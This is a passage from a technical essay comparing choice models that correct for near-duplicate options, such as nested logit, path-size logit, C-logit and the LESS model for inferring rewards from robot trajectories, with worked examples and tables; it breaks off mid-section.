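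The same rule works for the airline example if the two destinations are treated as attributes of equal value and the large airline has both. The large airline then gets the required share of 3/4 when the menu includes one small airline and 1/2 when it includes both small airlines.

For the walker, a "left" attribute and a "right" attribute of equal value give left 50 per cent and each right-hand route 16.7 per cent. The rule can also represent partial similarity. Suppose a fraction $f$ of each right-hand route's value comes from the common attribute and the rest from an attribute of its own, such as passing a particular window. If every route has a total value of 1, then

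$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + f + 3(1-f)} = \frac{1}{4-2f},$$

which rises from 25 per cent at $f=0$ to 33.3 per cent at $f=1/2$ and 50 per cent at $f=1$. Against any single right-hand route, left always gets an even chance.

The case for the rule rests on a theorem with two main conditions. The first, which supplements the swap test, is that removing a redundant duplicate doesn't change the probability of choosing anything unrelated to it. The second is a weakened form of independence. If the person picks from set $A$ more often than from set $B$ when each is offered with the same rival set, she must also do so with any other rival set, provided that neither rival set overlaps with $A$ or $B$. Gul and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently varied setting, a person satisfies both conditions if and only if she follows an attribute rule in which, for every attribute, at least two options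 have only that attribute.

The same variety lets an observer infer the attributes from the choices alone, so the modeller does not have to decide beforehand which options a person sees as similar. If the person ignores the colour of buses, colour does not appear among the inferred attributes. The values are unique up to a common factor, and the intensities up to a factor for each attribute. But most datasets have far less variety than this method needs. It needs options with a single attribute, many duplicates of those options, and enough menus to reach any choice probability between zero and one. With less variety, several sets of attributes can fit the same choices.

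Gul and colleagues also relate their rule to random-utility models, in which a person draws a ranking of all options at random, from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, and takes the best one available. The Boltzmann model with Gumbel shocks is one example. They prove that on a finite set of options every attribute rule is a random-utility model, and that attribute rules can approximate any random-utility model arbitrarily closely. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people choose an attribute before an option, since the rule could fit almost any choices that come from random rankings.

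Random-utility models share a restriction called regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of any option already there. People sometimes violate it. *Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (Ghaderi, 2026) describes the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is plainly worse than one option makes people choose that option more often. The attribute rule cannot reproduce this effect. Gul and colleagues suggest allowing attributes with negative values, so that a decoy with the same high price as an existing product would make that price count less against the product, but they leave the idea for later work.

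### Grouping the options in advance

Nested logit, which the transport economist Moshe Ben-Akiva proposed in 1973, asks less of the data and more of the modeller. (Logit is the econometricians' name for the Boltzmann formula.) The modeller first sorts the options into groups, or nests, and gives each group $k$ its own rationality coefficient $\beta_k$, at least as large as the coefficient $\beta$ that governs the choice between groups. The combined reward of a group is

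$$V_k = \frac{1}{\beta_k}\ln\sum_{i\in k} e^{\beta_k R_i},$$

and the probability of an option is the probability of its group times its probability within the group:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta V_k}}{\sum_l e^{\beta V_l}}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta_k R_i}}{\sum_{j\in k} e^{\beta_k R_j}}.$$

A group of $n$ equal options now gets a bonus of $\ln(n)/\beta_k$ instead of $\ln(n)/\beta$, so a large $\beta_k$ removes most of the distortion. The model can also be interpreted in terms of random shocks, with each option's total reward equal to its ordinary reward plus a shock of its own and a shock shared by the whole group, such as the sunlight that draws the walker to the right-hand side. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, give the correlation between the total rewards of two options in the same group as $1 - (\beta/\beta_k)^2$.

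With the three right-hand routes in one group, $P(\text{left}) = 1/(1 + 3^{\beta/\beta_k})$:

| β/β_k | Correlation within the group | P(left) | Each right-hand route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 30.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 36.6% | 21.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 43.2% | 18.9% |
| near 0 | near 1 | 50.0% | 16.7% |

A correlation of 0.75 removes only about half of the error, so a modeller who expects two options to be near-duplicates needs a correlation close to one. With the walker's original rewards and $\beta = 1$, listing the right side three times lowered the probability of left from 66.5 to 44.7 per cent, and a grouping with $\beta/\beta_k = 0.5$ (a correlation of 0.75) raises it only to 56.4 per cent.

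Pitis recommends nested logit for redundant actions because IIA continues to hold within each group. Between groups, IIA fails predictably. When the two extra routes join the menu, the log-odds of left against the original right-hand route rise by $(1-\beta/\beta_k)\ln 3$. An experimenter can therefore calculate $\beta/\beta_k$ by adding near-duplicates and measuring the shift. In this example, a shift of 0.55 means a ratio of one half.

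Nested logit also predicts that people are more sensitive to reward differences within a group than between groups. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\beta_k$ is 4, a reward difference of half a unit produces odds of 1.6 to 1 between groups but 7.4 to 1 within the group. That is plausible for two buses, where a traveller who doesn't care which she takes will board the one that leaves first. It is less plausible for paths a few centimetres apart, since the walker may not notice which is better. Nested logit cannot represent someone who groups options because she can't tell them apart.

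Choosing the groups is harder than fitting the coefficients. Four options can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire wrote in 1999 that nobody had proposed a technique for finding the best structure directly from data. The lecture slides *Nested logit models* note that even when the groups are fixed, the likelihood can have several peaks, so an estimation routine may stop at one that is not the highest.

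Cross-nested logit allows an option to belong to more than one group. It gives each option $i$ a degree of membership $\alpha_{ik}$ between zero and one in each group $k$, and multiplies $e^{\beta_k R_i}$ by $\alpha_{ik}$ wherever it appears. If the groups are the two destinations and the large airline is a full member of both, its choice probability approaches 3/4 with one rival and 1/2 with two as the correlation within groups approaches one. The attribute rule gives the same probabilities.

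The resemblance is only partial. Gul and colleagues point out that an attribute keeps the same value on every menu, whereas the weight of a group in cross-nested logit depends on which of its members are present. The modeller also has to supply the groups. *Path Size Logit Route Choice Models* (Duncan, Watling and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which the fitted cross-nested model tended to collapse to plain logit.

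The multinomial probit model uses correlated normal shocks, so in principle the modeller could avoid groups by giving every pair of options its own correlation. But a menu of 1,000 routes would then have about 500,000 variances and covariances, and the choice probabilities would have no closed-form expression. Corrections that take similarity from a map are therefore appealing because they need less computation.

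### Measuring overlap on a road network

Routes through a city rarely fall into tidy groups. One route may share its first mile with a second and its last mile with a third. Path-size logit therefore measures how much of each route is its own. Let $t_a$ be the length of road segment $a$, $c_i$ the total length of route $i$, and $N_a$ the number of routes on the menu that use the segment. The path size of route $i$ is

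$$S_i = \sum_{a\in i}\frac{t_a}{c_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N_a},$$

and the model multiplies the route's exponentiated reward by it:

$$P(i) = \frac{S_i^{\,b}\,e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j S_j^{\,b}\,e^{\beta R_j}}.$$

A route that shares no road with the others has a path size of 1, while three identical routes have a path size of 1/3 each. The exponent $b$ sets the strength of the correction, and researchers either fix it at 1 or estimate it. Since $S_i^{\,b} = e^{b\ln S_i}$, the correction adds $b\ln S_i$ to $\beta R_i$, so software for ordinary logit needs little change.

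Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire illustrate the problem with a commuter who has three routes to work, each equally long. Routes 2a and 2b are the same road except for a short stretch where they separate. Suppose each route takes 20 minutes and the separate stretch takes two. Then routes 2a and 2b each have a path size of

$$\frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac12 + \frac{2}{20}\cdot 1 = 0.55.$$

With $b=1$, route 1 has probability $1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55)$, or 47.6 per cent, and the other two have 26.2 per cent each. Plain logit gives each route a probability of one third, however short the separate stretch is.

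For the walker, if the right-hand routes share a fraction $f$ of their length and are otherwise separate, each has a path size of $1-2f/3$, and left is chosen with probability $1/(4-2f)$. This matches the attribute rule's formula. If each segment is an attribute whose value is its length, the attribute rule chooses route $i$ with probability proportional to $c_i S_i$, which is path-size logit with $b=1$ when all routes are equally long and equally good. When lengths differ, the two rules differ, because under the attribute rule every extra segment makes a route more attractive, while path-size logit accounts for length through the reward.

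C-logit, an earlier correction by Cascetta and colleagues in 1996, adds up the overlap between a route and every route on the menu, itself included, and divides by the total:

$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\Bigl[\sum_j \bigl(L_{ij}/\sqrt{L_iL_j}\bigr)^g\Bigr]^b},$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the length that routes $i$ and $j$ share, $L_i$ and $L_j$ are their full lengths, and $g$ is usually 1 or 2. In the commuter's case with $b=g=1$, routes 2a and 2b have a total overlap of 1.9 each, so route 1 gets 48.7 per cent. The correction is stronger than path size when the overlap is partial. If the walker's right-hand routes share half their length, C-logit gives left 40 per cent and path-size logit gives it 33.3.

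Both models give little basis for deciding which figure is right. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) report that Cascetta and colleagues proposed three versions of the overlap term without saying which to use. They report that this lack of guidance led to path-size logit, whose original form comes from a theory of choice among aggregate alternatives.

### How a route nobody takes can change the prediction

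Duncan and colleagues find that corrections of this kind are the most widely used in practice because they are quick to compute and comparatively easy to estimate. Their main defect is that they are sensitive to which routes are on the list. Suppose a driver has two separate and equally good 20-minute routes, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The modeller's route-finding program then adds a third that follows route 2 for ten minutes and continues through the suburbs for two hours. The driver will almost never take the third route, but because it overlaps with half of route 2, route 2's path size falls to 0.75 and its probability to about 43 per cent, while route 1's probability rises to about 57 per cent.

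Adding the new option has made an existing one more likely, which violates regularity. On a single fixed menu, path-size logit can be read as an ordinary model in which each option's utility gets a random shock, but no random-utility model can produce this effect across menus. People do violate regularity, for example when choosing among options that include a decoy, but there is no evidence that an absurd detour makes drivers avoid the sensible road it branches from.

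One remedy is to count a route less if it is much longer than the one it overlaps with. Generalised path-size logit counts each route $k$ in $N_a$ as $(c_i/c_k)^\lambda$ instead of 1. With $\lambda=1$, the two-hour detour counts as 0.15 of a route and the probability of route 2 rises back to 48 per cent. A larger $\lambda$ gives bad routes even less weight but exaggerates tiny differences between good ones, and Duncan and colleagues note that the best-fitting values tend to be so large that they are hard to interpret.

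Their own model, adaptive path-size logit, weights each route by its choice probability relative to that of the route it overlaps with, so a route that nobody takes hardly counts. This removes $\lambda$, but the probabilities now depend on path sizes that depend on the probabilities, so a computer has to solve iteratively for values that agree. The model is also no longer a random-utility model, because the non-random part of a route's utility depends on how often people choose it. *A bounded path size route choice model excluding unrealistic routes* presents a later variant that leaves out the routes nobody takes.

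Another difficulty is that travellers may not dislike overlap. *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice* (Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy, 2007) found that, in trips combining trains with other transport, overlap near the home or the destination made a route less attractive, but overlap on the train section made it more attractive. Perhaps a section that several routes share gives the traveller more ways to continue if something goes wrong. For urban transit, *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2021) calls the research on travellers' perception of overlap inconclusive.

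*Path Size and Overlap in Multi-modal Transport Networks* treats the basic path-size term as an approximation to correlated shocks, and distinguishes it from an extended version that penalises longer overlapping routes and adds a new decision mechanism. A positive effect of overlap is hard to explain as a correction for double counting and looks more like a preference, which belongs in the reward.

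When inferring rewards, it is easy to confuse the effect of overlap with a preference. The lecture slides *Route choice models* warn that path size is correlated with other attributes of a route, observed and unobserved, and may give biased estimates. For example, if most of the overlapping routes in a city use the same motorway, someone who fits a model with the wrong overlap term may conclude that drivers dislike motorways.

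Researchers in IRL have mostly not taken up these corrections. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, note that a well-known 2021 survey of IRL has no transport-specific treatment of overlapping paths. Their own review shows that, under stated assumptions, maximum-entropy IRL gives the same distribution over whole routes as recursive logit, in which a driver chooses one road segment at a time. That distribution follows the Boltzmann formula, so overlapping routes distort it in the usual way.

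Some versions of recursive logit allow correlated shocks, including one that nests the choices at each junction. Another approach divides travel demand directly among road segments, which accounts for overlap without a list of routes. But Tran and colleagues point out that many mixtures of routes can produce the same traffic on every segment, so this approach may not reveal what individual drivers want.

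### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule in 1972 that also starts from shared properties. A person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its value, discards every option that lacks it, picks another aspect, and continues until one option remains. In the formula that Gul and colleagues give, an aspect is the set $B$ of options that have it, with value $u(B)$, and the probability of choosing $i$ from menu $A$ is

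$$P(i\mid A) = \frac{\sum_B u(B)\,P(i\mid A\cap B)}{\sum_{B:\,B\cap A\neq\emptyset} u(B)}.$$

Elimination by aspects agrees with the attribute rule on the walker's menu, because picking the "left" aspect leaves only one route. The two rules differ for the airlines. If destinations are the only aspects, a traveller who picks the first destination discards the airline that doesn't serve it. Only the second destination can then separate the remaining two airlines, and only the large one serves it. She therefore always flies with the large airline, although she is indifferent between carriers and should choose it three quarters or half of the time. Gul and colleagues state that no choice of aspects and values brings elimination by aspects close to the correct figures, whereas attribute rules can approximate every version of it.

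### What each correction requires

The rules agree about the extreme cases. They differ when options are partly alike and in what the modeller has to know.

| Correction | What the modeller supplies | P(left), right-hand routes unrelated | Half alike | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute rule | Attributes and values, or choices from a great many menus | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Nested logit | Groups, and the correlation in each | 25% | 31.5% | 50% |
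| Path-size logit | A map and a list of realistic routes | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| C-logit | The same, and a version of the overlap term | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Elimination by aspects | Aspects and their values | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |

("Half alike" means a correlation of 0.5 for nested logit, half the length for the two route models, and half the value for the others. The route models have their exponents set to one.)

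Nested logit suits a menu with obvious groups, such as buses and trains, especially if an experimenter can add a near-duplicate option to estimate the correlation. The attribute rule suits options that overlap in several ways, if the modeller knows which properties people care about. Path-size logit is popular for road networks, despite its defects, because the modeller can compute the shared length of any two routes from a map without surveying travellers. But shared length measures physical overlap, while route choice depends on the similarity that travellers perceive.

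### Why these rules do not carry over to a continuum

A continuum of paths has no natural boundaries between groups, so the modeller has to choose them, and the choice changes the predictions. In the earlier example, the room has a gap half a metre wide to the left of the table and three metres of open floor to the right. If the modeller makes each side one group, nested logit with a correlation near one gives a 50 per cent probability of going left. If she divides the floor on the right into six half-metre strips, so that each group is as wide as the gap, the probability of going left is one seventh, the same as in the uncorrected model. Two paths a centimetre apart can also fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the model treats them as unrelated. Letting a path belong to several groups reduces this problem, and a continuous form of cross-nested logit exists, but the modeller still has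 to choose how far each group extends.

The attribute rule has a similar problem. Gul and colleagues define it for finite menus whose options each have finitely many attributes. Two options either share an attribute or do not, but the length of a path is a number. If every exact length counts as a separate attribute, paths of 6.01 and 6.02 metres have nothing in common and the formula reduces to Luce's rule. Rounding to the nearest metre still gives paths of 6.49 and 6.51 metres different attributes. Elimination by aspects has the same problem.

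Path size fails in open space because it counts overlap only where routes coincide exactly. Two walks from door to desk across an open floor can run a centimetre apart without sharing any stretch, so each has a path size of 1 and gets no correction. If infinitely many paths share a stretch, such as a fixed route out of the doorway, $N_a$ is infinite and that stretch adds nothing to the path size of any of them. A programmer could lay a grid over the floor and count shared cells, but the overlap would then depend on the cell size. Drawing a finite sample of paths doesn't help, since paths drawn at random from open space almost never coincide.

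C-logit needs the least change to handle continuous options, because it adds up overlaps between pairs of routes. One could replace shared length with a similarity that falls gradually as two paths move apart, and replace the sum over routes with an integral over the menu. The modeller would still have to choose the distance at which similarity fades and a base measure for the integral. Bobu and colleagues arrive at a correction of this form for robot trajectories, although they start from the attribute rule.

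## The LESS model: dividing by the number of similar trajectories

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the number of similar trajectories available. A trajectory with a hundred near-duplicates gets about a hundredth of its original weight, so the group together gets about as much weight as a single trajectory. The derivation starts from the attribute rule, in which a person picks an attribute and then an option that has it.

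### The feature vector as the only attribute

To apply the attribute rule to trajectories, Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's whole feature vector as a single attribute. A path that is 7 metres long and stays 1 metre from the table has the attribute (7, 1), and shares it only with paths that have exactly the same two numbers. Reward depends on a trajectory only through its feature vector, so all of these paths have the same reward $R$, and the value of the attribute can be $e^{\beta R}$.

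Each trajectory now has one attribute, which leaves one term in the attribute rule's sum:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\sum_{\hat\phi} e^{\beta R(\hat\phi)}}\cdot\frac{1}{n(\xi)}.$$

Here $\hat\phi$ runs over the distinct feature vectors of the available trajectories, and $n(\xi)$ is the number of trajectories with the same vector as $\xi$. The first factor is the Boltzmann formula with feature vectors in place of trajectories. The second factor divides each vector's probability evenly among the trajectories that have it, so three paths with identical vectors share the probability of one option.

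The theory behind the attribute rule still applies up to this point. Gul and colleagues describe "extended Luce rules", which take an ordinary Luce rule and add copies of each option that differ only in something the person ignores. The formula above is one of these rules, with the feature vector as the original option and the trajectories as its copies. If the original Luce rule has enough variety, the extended rule meets the conditions of their theorem.

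In open space, though, two paths almost never have exactly the same feature vector. Nearly every $n(\xi)$ is then 1, and the formula gives the same answers as the Boltzmann model.

### Grading the similarity

Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test for a shared vector with a similarity function $s$, which is high for two trajectories with close feature vectors and low for two with distant ones. The second factor becomes

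$$\frac{s(\phi(\xi),\phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\bar\xi} s(\phi(\xi),\phi(\bar\xi))}.$$

The numerator is the trajectory's similarity to itself, and the denominator is its total similarity to everything on the menu, itself included.

For this to work as a count of near-duplicates, $s$ must never be negative, must give the same answer whichever trajectory comes first, and must be highest when the two vectors are identical. It must also give every trajectory the same similarity to itself. The numerator is then a constant, which we can set to 1. The sum over distinct feature vectors in the first factor is also the same for every trajectory. Both constants cancel when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one, leaving

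$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\bar\xi} s(\phi(\xi),\phi(\bar\xi))}.$$

On a continuous menu an integral takes the place of the sum. It gives the feature density of a trajectory, which measures how crowded its region is:

$$D(\xi) = \int s(\phi(\xi),\phi(\bar\xi))\,d\bar\xi, \qquad p(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}/D(\xi)}{\int e^{\beta R(\bar\xi)}/D(\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}.$$

This is the LESS model, usually written $p(\xi)\propto e^{\beta R(\xi)}/D(\xi)$. Bobu and colleagues set $\beta$ to one, as they do for the Boltzmann density. Doubling $s$ everywhere doubles every $D$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only relative similarity matters.

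### The walker's four paths

In the menu with one path to the left of the table and three equally good ones to the right, suppose that each right-hand path has a similarity of 0.5 to the other two and 0 to the left-hand path. Each right-hand path then has a density of $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$, and the left-hand path has a density of 1. Dividing by density gives the four paths weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. These sum to 2.5, so the walker goes left with probability 0.40 and takes each right-hand path with probability 0.20.

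In general, if the similarity between any two right-hand paths is $f$, each has a density of $1+2f$. The right side then counts as $3/(1+2f)$ options:

| Similarity among right-hand paths | Density of each | Right side counts as | P(left) | Each right-hand path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 options | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 options | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 options | 40.0% | 20.0% |
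| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.2 options | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 option | 50.0% | 16.7% |

Bobu and colleagues present the model by setting the last row against the first, which is the Boltzmann prediction.

The correction works the same way when rewards differ. With the walker's original rewards, $\beta=1$ and the right side listed three times, the probability of left is 44.7 per cent without the correction. LESS raises it back to 66.5 per cent if the three listings are fully similar, and to 59.3 per cent if their similarity is 0.5.

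The odds between two trajectories show how the model departs from IIA:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta(R(a)-R(b))}\cdot\frac{D(b)}{D(a)}.$$

An added option changes these odds only by changing the densities of $a$ and $b$. An option that resembles neither leaves the odds unchanged, while one that resembles only $b$ shifts them in favour of $a$. Adding the two extra right-hand paths, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the original right-hand path, raises the log-odds of left against the original by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for perfect duplicates.

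All of this assumes that left and right are dissimilar, but the walker's two features do not ensure that. If every path on the menu is 7 metres long and stays 1 metre from the table, all four have the same feature vector. Each then has a density of 4, so dividing by density has no effect, and the probability of going left is again 25 per cent. The similarity function needs a feature that distinguishes the two sides, such as sideways position, even if the walker does not care which side she takes. Bobu and colleagues allow $s$ to include features that have no effect on reward.

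A designer may also want to merge trajectories that have the same features. Stanford's *Reward Models*, a set of course slides, lists this as a desirable property, because a robot's sensors may not capture the difference between two paths it takes.

### A different base measure

Written out with its volume element, LESS is

$$p(\xi)\,d\xi \;\propto\; e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\frac{d\xi}{D(\xi)}.$$

LESS is a Boltzmann model whose base measure is $d\xi/D(\xi)$ instead of $d\xi$. It keeps the exponential form, so every argument for that form that takes the base measure as given still applies. Those arguments do not determine which base measure to use, and LESS is one way to choose it.

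The room has a half-metre gap to the left of the table and three metres of open floor to the right. If the walker sees all paths on the same side as fully alike, $D$ is 0.5 on the left and 3 on the right. Dividing volume by density gives each side a total measure of one, so if all paths are equally good, she goes left half the time, compared with one seventh of the time in the uncorrected model. Describing each path by five waypoints made the right side 7,776 times as large as the left, but it also makes the right side's density 7,776 times as large as the left's, so she still goes left half the time.

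In most cases paths on one side differ somewhat in their features, and the cancellation is only approximate. Let $g(\phi)$ be the volume of trajectories per unit of feature space near the vector $\phi$. If $s$ depends only on the distance between two vectors and $g$ hardly changes over the distance at which $s$ fades, then $D \approx c\,g(\phi)$ for some constant $c$. The measure that LESS puts on a small region of feature space is then

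$$\frac{g(\phi)\,d\phi}{D} \approx \frac{g(\phi)\,d\phi}{c\,g(\phi)} = \frac{d\phi}{c}.$$

LESS weights feature space roughly evenly, whereas the uncorrected model weights trajectory space evenly. Bobu and colleagues likewise describe the density after reweighting as approximately uniform.

Dividing by the number of similar trajectories also reduces the influence of the sampler that generates the menu. If the sampler draws twice as many paths from one region, the density there roughly doubles, and the division removes the extra weight.

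LESS still depends on a choice of coordinates, but that choice is now made through the features. The driver on an empty road is again indifferent between all speeds. If the feature is speed, LESS predicts that she drives below half the top speed about half the time, almost regardless of whether the modeller integrates over speed or braking distance. If the feature is braking distance, the prediction is about a quarter of the time. It is still better to make this choice through features than through waypoints, because a modeller can ask whether a person judges drives by speed or by braking distance, whereas the number of waypoints in a program has nothing to do with that person.

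An observer cannot separate the base measure from the reward using choices from a single menu, so on that menu LESS makes the same predictions as an uncorrected Boltzmann model of someone who dislikes crowded regions, with reward $R(\xi)-\ln D(\xi)/\beta$. She can tell the two models apart only if she restricts the reward, for example to a weighted sum of features, or sees the person choose from a second menu that is crowded in different places.

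### The likeness to path-size logit

Path-size logit multiplies a route's exponentiated reward by $S_i^{\,b}$, where the path size $S_i$ measures how much of the route is its own. With $b=1$ and $1/D$ in place of $S$, it has the same form as LESS:

$$P(i)\propto S_i\,e^{\beta R_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\xi)\propto \frac{1}{D(\xi)}\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}.$$

For $n$ identical routes, $S$ is $1/n$ and $D$ is $n$, so the two models agree exactly.

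They diverge slightly under partial overlap. Suppose that all routes are equally long and that we use the shared fraction of their length as the similarity between two routes. The density of a route is then the average, along its length, of the number of routes that use each stretch. Path size is the average of one over that number. If the three right-hand routes share half their length, the averages are

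$$D = \tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 2, \qquad S = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac23.$$

Dividing by 2 gives left 40 per cent, and multiplying by 2/3 gives it 33.3 per cent. The reciprocal of an average is never larger than the average of the reciprocals, so dividing by density always penalises an overlapping route at least as much as path size does. With this choice of similarity, the LESS formula is C-logit with its exponents set to one.

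The exponent is a bigger difference. Duncan and colleagues treat it as a parameter that researchers estimate from observed routes, while LESS in effect fixes it at 1. If LESS divided by $D^b$, a group of $n$ identical paths would count as $n^{1-b}$ options, so they would count as one only when $b=1$. With $b=0.5$, the walker's three right-hand paths would count as 1.73 options, and she would go left 36.6 per cent of the time.

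Nested logit gives the same figure when $\beta/\beta_k$, the ratio of the rationality coefficient between groups to the one within them, is 0.5. The two match because $n$ identical options count as $n^{\beta/\beta_k}$ options in nested logit, so $b$ corresponds to $1-\beta/\beta_k$. *The Path Size Factor Revisited* derives its own version of the path-size correction partly from a simplification of nested logit. Fixing $b$ at 1 is comparable to assuming that fully similar paths have almost perfectly correlated shocks. A modeller with enough choice data could estimate $b$ for trajectories too.

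LESS also partly avoids a problem that absurd detours cause in path-size logit. A two-hour route through the suburbs lowers the path size of the 20-minute route it branches from, even though nobody takes the detour. If travel time is among the features, LESS gives the two routes a similarity near zero, so the detour barely affects the 20-minute route's density.

This protection fails when a small difference in features makes a large difference in reward. Suppose the walker is carrying coffee and has one good path on each side. The observer adds a right-hand path that clips the corner of the table, which would spill the coffee, so she never takes it. It differs from the good right-hand path by a few centimetres, and the similarity between the two is 0.8. Adding it raises the density of the good right-hand path from 1 to 1.8, which raises the predicted probability that she goes left from 50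 to 64 per cent. With ten such paths, that probability rises to 90 per cent.

This happens because $D$ counts trajectories without regard to their reward. Duncan and colleagues' remedy for roads is to weight each overlapping route by how likely people are to choose it. This could in principle work here too, but it would require solving for densities and probabilities together.

### What the attribute rule loses along the way

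In the clipped table, adding a path makes the left-hand path more likely, which violates regularity. Every attribute rule satisfies regularity, so LESS is not an attribute rule, even though Bobu and colleagues started from one.

The break happens when $s$ becomes graded. Fractional similarities are harmless in themselves, because whole-number intensities, suitably scaled, can match any set of fractions as closely as one likes. But once similarity is a matter of degree, every trajectory has every feature vector on the menu as an attribute to some degree, and the attribute rule would have to sum over all of them:

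$$P(\xi) = \sum_{\hat\phi}\frac{e^{\beta R(\hat\phi)}}{\sum_{\phi'} e^{\beta R(\phi')}}\cdot\frac{s(\hat\phi,\phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\bar\xi}s(\hat\phi,\phi(\bar\xi))}.$$

This formula describes someone who picks a feature vector by the Boltzmann rule and then a path close to it. It does not correct for near-duplicates. If the walker's three right-hand paths have slightly different vectors, they count as three attributes, and the left path has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen however similar those three are. LESS keeps only the term for the trajectory's own vector and rescales the result. The correction depends on this shortcut, which the theorem behind the attribute rule does not support.

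Graded similarity also does not sort options into groups. Duplicates do form groups in a sufficiently varied setting, because Gul and colleagues show that if $a$ duplicates $b$ and $b$ duplicates $c$, then $a$ duplicates $c$. Suppose instead that the three right-hand paths run side by side, and that the middle one has a similarity of 0.5 to each neighbour, while the outer two have a similarity of zero to each other. Their densities are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. LESS gives the left path a probability of 35.3 per cent, each outer path 23.5 per cent and the middle path 17.6 per cent, although all four are equally good.

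The same thing happens at the edge of any crowded region. A path along a wall has neighbours on only one side, so its density is about half that of a path in the open, and LESS gives it about twice the weight. This extra weight comes from how the model counts neighbours, and it is hard to see why a person would prefer the edge of a wide passage for that reason.

LESS compares options only two at a time, so it also cannot fully capture the airline example, where the large airline serves both destinations and the two small ones together duplicate it. For LESS to give the large airline its correct share of 3/4 against one rival, the large airline's exponentiated reward has to be three times the rival's. Its correct share against both rivals is 1/2. If each small airline has a similarity of 0.5 to the large one and zero to the other small one, LESS predicts 52.9 per cent, which is much closer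 than the 60 per cent predicted by Luce's rule. LESS predicts exactly 50 per cent only if both small airlines are fully similar to the large one and completely unlike each other, which is impossible if similarity is a function of the distance between feature vectors.

### Where the psychology stops

The psychological claim in LESS is that people group similar options together, so a new version of an option takes choices mainly from the versions already on the menu. Debreu's example of the music listener makes this plausible, and experimenters can test it. It does not follow that people judge similarity by the distance between feature vectors that a robot's designer chose. Gul and colleagues infer similarity from the person's choices, whereas Bobu and colleagues have the modeller define it before seeing any choices. Defining it in advance is practical because a robot rarely gets to watch someone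 choose from many menus, but the definition may be wrong for a particular person.

Lumping also does not imply division by $D$ itself. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$, or ignoring trajectories with very low reward when computing the density, would also reduce the share of crowded regions. The argument for dividing by exactly $D$ is that it gives the right answer for perfect duplicates. For options that are half alike, the derivation gives no reason to prefer 40 per cent to the 33.3 per cent of path-size logit.

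LESS also doesn't specify how the person arrives at a choice. The walker may decide on a side first and a path second, or she may be unable to tell neighbouring paths apart. If she can't tell them apart, she should respond less to reward differences among neighbours than to differences between the two sides. But LESS uses one $\beta$ throughout. At $\beta=1$, two neighbouring paths with equal densities and rewards half a unit apart have odds of 1.6 to 1, and so do two unrelated paths with equal densities and the same reward difference.

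Choices between two options cannot distinguish LESS from the Boltzmann model. Both options have the same density, one plus their similarity, so the densities cancel and LESS gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. An experiment to distinguish the models has to offer at least three options, with some pairs more similar than others.

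## Choosing the features, the similarity function and the bandwidth

A modeller who uses LESS has to choose the features on which similarity depends, a similarity function, a bandwidth σ (the distance in feature space over which two trajectories still count as similar), and a value for β. The order matters because a bandwidth of 0.2 means nothing until the features have units, and a β fitted with the wrong bandwidth will partly correct for that error instead of measuring how careful the person is.

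### Features and their units

The features that determine reward are a natural first choice, but similarity may depend on others, such as the side of the table on which the walker passes. Bobu and colleagues also mention using the trajectory itself, meaning the coordinates of all its waypoints. The modeller then doesn't have to decide what matters to the person, but there are two drawbacks. First, distance grows with the number of waypoints, so the bandwidth has to grow too. Two parallel paths 10 cm apart are 0.22 m apart in feature space with five waypoints and 0.71 m apart with fifty. Second, LESS with a small bandwidth weights feature space evenly, so when feature space is trajectory space, the model reduces to Boltzmann except near the boundaries.

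The units of the features also affect which options count as similar. For example, a right-hand path that is 7 metres long and stays 1 metre from the table has features (7, 1). With both features in metres, a wider path at (7, 1.5) is closer to it than a longer path at (8, 1), with a distance of 0.5 against 1. If a programmer records the distance from the table in centimetres, the gaps become 50 and 1, and the longer path is closer. The mistake is easy to miss because it has no effect on a Boltzmann model, where a weight of 3 per metre becomes 0.03 per centimetre. Rescaling all the features by the same factor is also harmless if σ is rescaled by that factor too.

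A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation over the menu. This removes the units, but it makes similarity depend on what else is on the menu. A few trajectories that pass 10 metres from the table would raise the standard deviation of distance from the table, and the ordinary paths would then count as more similar on that feature. The alternative is to weight each feature by how much people attend to it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) draw on psychological research suggesting that people learn how much each feature should count when they judge similarity, so these weights probably differ between tasks and between people.

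### The Gaussian similarity function

For the similarity function, Bobu and colleagues use a Gaussian:

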